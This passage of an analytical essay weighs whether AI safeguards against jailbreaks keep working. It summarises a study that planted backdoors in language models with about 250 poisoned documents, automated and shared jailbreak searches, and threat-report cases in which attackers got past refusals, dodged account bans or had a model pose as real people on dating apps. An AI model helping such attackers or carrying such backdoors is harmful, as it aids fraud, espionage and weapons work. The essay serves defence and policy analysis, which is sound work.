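Most of these results come from programming interfaces, which let developers build a company's model into their own software. An attacker usually has more control through an interface than through an app, because interface customers can write the model's standing instructions and supply earlier parts of a conversation, while app users can often do little more than type messages or upload files. A company can also put different filters on its app and its interface. The leaderboard results are therefore only a rough guide to how well the apps resist attacks. A proper comparison would run the same attacks on the same model through both.

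Fine-tuning services give customers more influence over a closed model by letting them train it further on their own examples. In February 2025, FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* reported that a fine-tuning attack known to be powerful against OpenAI's models also was against other companies' models. At the time, Google did not block harmful training data for Gemini. Companies may have tightened these services since, but a jailbreak test of the standard model can't show whether they have.

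The gains do not carry over to models with downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall or fix copies that people already have. According to a summary of Davies's talk, such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful requests for its leaderboard, and used other open-weight models to rate those requests because closed models often refused.

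## Whether the added cost will last and stop real attackers

Experts now need hours to jailbreak some systems, when they once needed minutes. This protects people only if jailbreaking stays slow after somebody finds a jailbreak, and if real attackers need a jailbreak at all.

### The 250-document study

The gains might not last if getting past safeguards is becoming easier relative to maintaining them, as Bengio and colleagues suggested in November 2025. Their main evidence was a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious documents in a model's training data.

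*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents an attacker needs to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. If the attack worked, the trigger would make the model write gibberish.

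A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier researchers had assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would have been about 600 times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

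This is reasonable evidence that poisoning gets easier relative to defence as models grow. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, while the attacker's work stayed the same. If the work of checking data rises in proportion to its size, the defender's work grew more than 20-fold. But Souly and colleagues did not measure how much work any defence takes, and checking data may take little work compared with training a model on it.

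They also point out that defenders have an advantage against data poisoning, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. With jailbreaks, the attacker can study a finished system before choosing an attack.

The study is only indirectly relevant to jailbreaks by ordinary users, who cannot alter the training data and would not know the trigger unless whoever planted it told them. The trigger makes the model write gibberish, which is a nuisance but does not help anyone build a weapon.

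In a second set of experiments, which came closer to jailbreaking, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that taught them to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. To attack a commercial model this way, however, someone would have to get poisoned examples into the company's fine-tuning data, and researchers know less about how feasible that is.

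The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive later safety training, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. The November claim may still be right, but this study supports it only for poisoning. It is not evidence that a jailbreak that took seven hours to find in 2025 will soon take less time.

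### Automated and shared attacks

Another, more direct threat to these gains is that software can do more of the searching for jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues estimated that an automated search would find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58.

Developers can run the same kind of search before they release a model, without risking their accounts. Timm and colleagues argue that weaknesses this search finds with little effort are also easy to fix. Automation should therefore hurt careless developers most. It could still favour attackers in the long run, since they need only one weakness that the developer missed.

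The other threat is that people can share jailbreaks. Suppose an expert's time costs $200 an hour and a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find, so finding it costs $1,400. If the expert shares it with 1,000 people and it works for all of them, the cost is $1.40 each. The table extends the example to a system that takes 100 hours to break, as one version of Anthropic's classifiers did.

| People who use the jailbreak before the company blocks it | Cost per person, 7 hours to find | Cost per person, 100 hours to find |
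|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,400 | $20,000 |
| 10 | $140 | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | $1.40 | $20 |

Raising the time needed to find the jailbreak from seven hours to 100 multiplies the search time per user by about 14. Blocking the jailbreak after ten people have used it, instead of 1,000, multiplies the search time per user by 100. On these assumptions, a company might gain more from finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly than from making them harder to discover.

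The example leaves out the effort of finding a shared jailbreak and learning to use it. The company will also probably notice a method sooner if it circulates more widely. Timm and colleagues usually adapted the public techniques they used because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts. The ideas behind the prompts still worked on some models, so a fix may block one version of an attack but leave the next expert an idea to adapt.

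Attackers can also share access without publishing anything. In 2026, Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to its models from countries where it offers no service. The platform's developers dealt with the safeguards for their customers, who did not need the skills to do so themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report on activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes this case and many of those below.

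### Patching and bug bounties

The best evidence that fast patching works comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which measured how well a company could block new kinds of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples. With the two most efficient methods, one example of each kind cut the success rate of those attacks more than fifteenfold. Every method tested also gave some protection against variants of the attacks, though false refusals generally increased.

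These results show what a company can do once it has an example, but not how long it takes to get one. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly may go unnoticed for months.

Bug bounties can provide examples sooner. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a model with the latest classifiers, and the programme also tests whether Anthropic's monitoring detects their attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biology bounty an ongoing programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026).

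Bounties can buy a lot of searching per dollar, because companies pay only for success. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 held more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne. The prizes came to about $15 per hour of participants' time, far below the $200 assumed above for an expert.

Rewards of this size also compete with the black market. Someone selling a jailbreak to 1,000 buyers would have to charge each more than $35 to earn more than Anthropic's top payment. Such a reward may persuade a talented hobbyist to report a jailbreak, but it will not tempt a terrorist group. Both companies also choose who may take part.

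Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the bounties work. Participants in Anthropic's programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to reveal a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. This secrecy is sensible, since a fixed jailbreak might still work on another company's model, but the public then depends on Anthropic to learn what the programme has found. OpenAI's higher reward could mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that the company wants more people to look.

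### Account bans and identity checks

A blocked request can be useful to a company even if the attacker later gets an answer elsewhere, because it shows investigators where to look. Anthropic discovered the covert research platform after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, which a military institute was to carry out, could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to the platform, banned the associated accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and the authorities.

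The platform's operator regained access within days of the ban and was using Claude for development again within weeks. The platform also began using other companies' more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse. The classifier had worked as intended, but the researchers could still get help from a less careful developer.

Well-funded organisations can treat the loss of accounts as a routine expense. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into Alibaba's own models, and that they quickly switched to a second group of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. The operators were not trying to jailbreak Claude, but someone who was could use accounts in the same way. If a company closed each of 5,000 accounts after 20 attempts, the attacker would still get 100,000 attempts.

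Other attackers use accounts that belong to someone else. A political hacker whom Anthropic investigated in 2026 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen customer credentials. Closing such an account cuts off the customer as well as the thief, who may have more stolen credentials.

Account bans probably deter amateurs much more than organised groups. They are more useful when a company reviews a customer's behaviour across many sessions. In one of Anthropic's cases, a group in northern Yemen divided its work on guided weapons so that no single session revealed its purpose, and investigators had to consider the sessions together to identify it.

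Companies could make new accounts harder to obtain by checking the identity of customers who want help with sensitive subjects. Anthropic concludes that "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" is through programmes for trusted users. It argues that a classifier can identify the content of a request but often not its purpose. Two of the researchers it investigated were redesigning toxins, which could lead to either medicines or poisons, and its classifier allowed most of their requests by design.

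Anthropic already makes a similar distinction in cybersecurity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a verification programme that lets security professionals keep using the company's models for work that could serve either attack or defence.

Some evidence suggests that restricting access helps. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period its 2026 threat report covers, apart from one case of illicit copying. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. But customers could use Fable 5 for only about the last two months of the period, and Mythos was never open to the general public, so attackers had much less opportunity to misuse either than they had with older models.

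Some attackers can also get around identity checks. The same criminal had automated ways to get verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, so a check that requires only a document might stop few professional attackers.

### What documented attackers achieved

The threat reports of 2025 were fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities in cyber operations. In one case from the same series, Russian-speaking users wanted help with malware. The models refused direct requests for exploits and for software that records keystrokes, but they helped with supporting tools. OpenAI judged that the users could have found equivalent help in public sources.

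In August 2025, Anthropic described its safeguards as "generally effective", while acknowledging that criminals kept looking for ways around them.

Its 2026 threat report describes attackers who achieved a good deal more:

- A Russian espionage group used AI throughout its operations and targeted more than 20 organisations. From one government technology authority, it stole over 300,000 national identity records.
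- Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. After breaking into a software company, one affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.
- A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played the part of real people. In two weeks, its 4,700 artificial personas talked to at least 25,000 users.

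Some of these attackers did not need a jailbreak. The instructions behind the dating apps looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Even a system that takes an expert 1,000 hours to jailbreak could help with this kind of fraud, because nothing in the request would look harmful.

The difference between the two years does not necessarily mean that safeguards became weaker. OpenAI assessed whether its models gave attackers capabilities they could not get elsewhere, whereas Anthropic also considered the speed and scale of attacks. Faster attacks may reach more victims even if the attackers gain no new capability. Models also became much better at long tasks in the meantime, so an attacker who got past the safeguards could do more.

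Safeguards seem to have had more effect on weapons and biology, though the results were still mixed. Claude refused many requests from the group in Yemen but gave it enough help to work on guidance software. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but by the time of the ban the group had built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude.

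In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have. This is the clearest example in the threat report of a safeguard reducing harm without stopping the user. But Anthropic made the estimate itself, and the effect will shrink if weaker models without such safeguards become more capable.

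AI is also only one part of many operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian propaganda campaign in Latin America that used ChatGPT and a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. However, much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know who was behind it. Making AI help harder to get would have hindered only some of this work.

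The largest published set of cases concerns cyberattacks. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to help develop malware. The share that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

That increase suggests safeguards were not keeping serious attackers away from Claude. But Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their risk score also includes how much the model could contribute to the harm. The figures therefore cover only the attackers Anthropic caught and studied, who may differ from the rest.

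### Attackers who gave up

Threat reports cannot show how many people a safeguard deterred, because someone who gives up after a few refusals rarely becomes a case worth reporting. The number of cases a company finds depends on three things:

$$C=N(1-g)\,d$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who try to misuse the system, $g$ is the share who give up, and $d$ is the share of the rest whom the company detects. If 1,000 people try, 90% give up, and the company detects half of those who persist, it will find 50 cases. It will also find 50 if only 100 people try and none give up, even though the safeguard was very effective in the first situation and useless in the second.

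Publishing more cases would not solve this problem. An increase in $C$ could mean that more people tried, fewer gave up or the company became better at catching them. Companies also choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse, so they probably overstate what the average attacker achieves. The examples also leave out anyone skilled enough to avoid detection.

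A company could use its own records to count the accounts that stopped asking for harmful help after a first refusal, measure how long banned users took to return, or compare similar groups of users before and after it introduced a new classifier. These figures would be imperfect, since curious people and researchers also trigger refusals, but they would come closer to measuring deterrence than a list of cases does.

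If attackers stopped using a company's model, the company would not know whether they had abandoned their plans or gone to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Someone who disappears from one company's records may be continuing on an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

The International AI Safety Report acknowledges the lack of evidence. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that there were "important evidence gaps" about how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because developers release new models too quickly for researchers to test safeguards under realistic conditions and collect systematic data. The February 2026 edition lists "limited evidence on how effective safeguards are" across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers. It adds that developers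 vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring.
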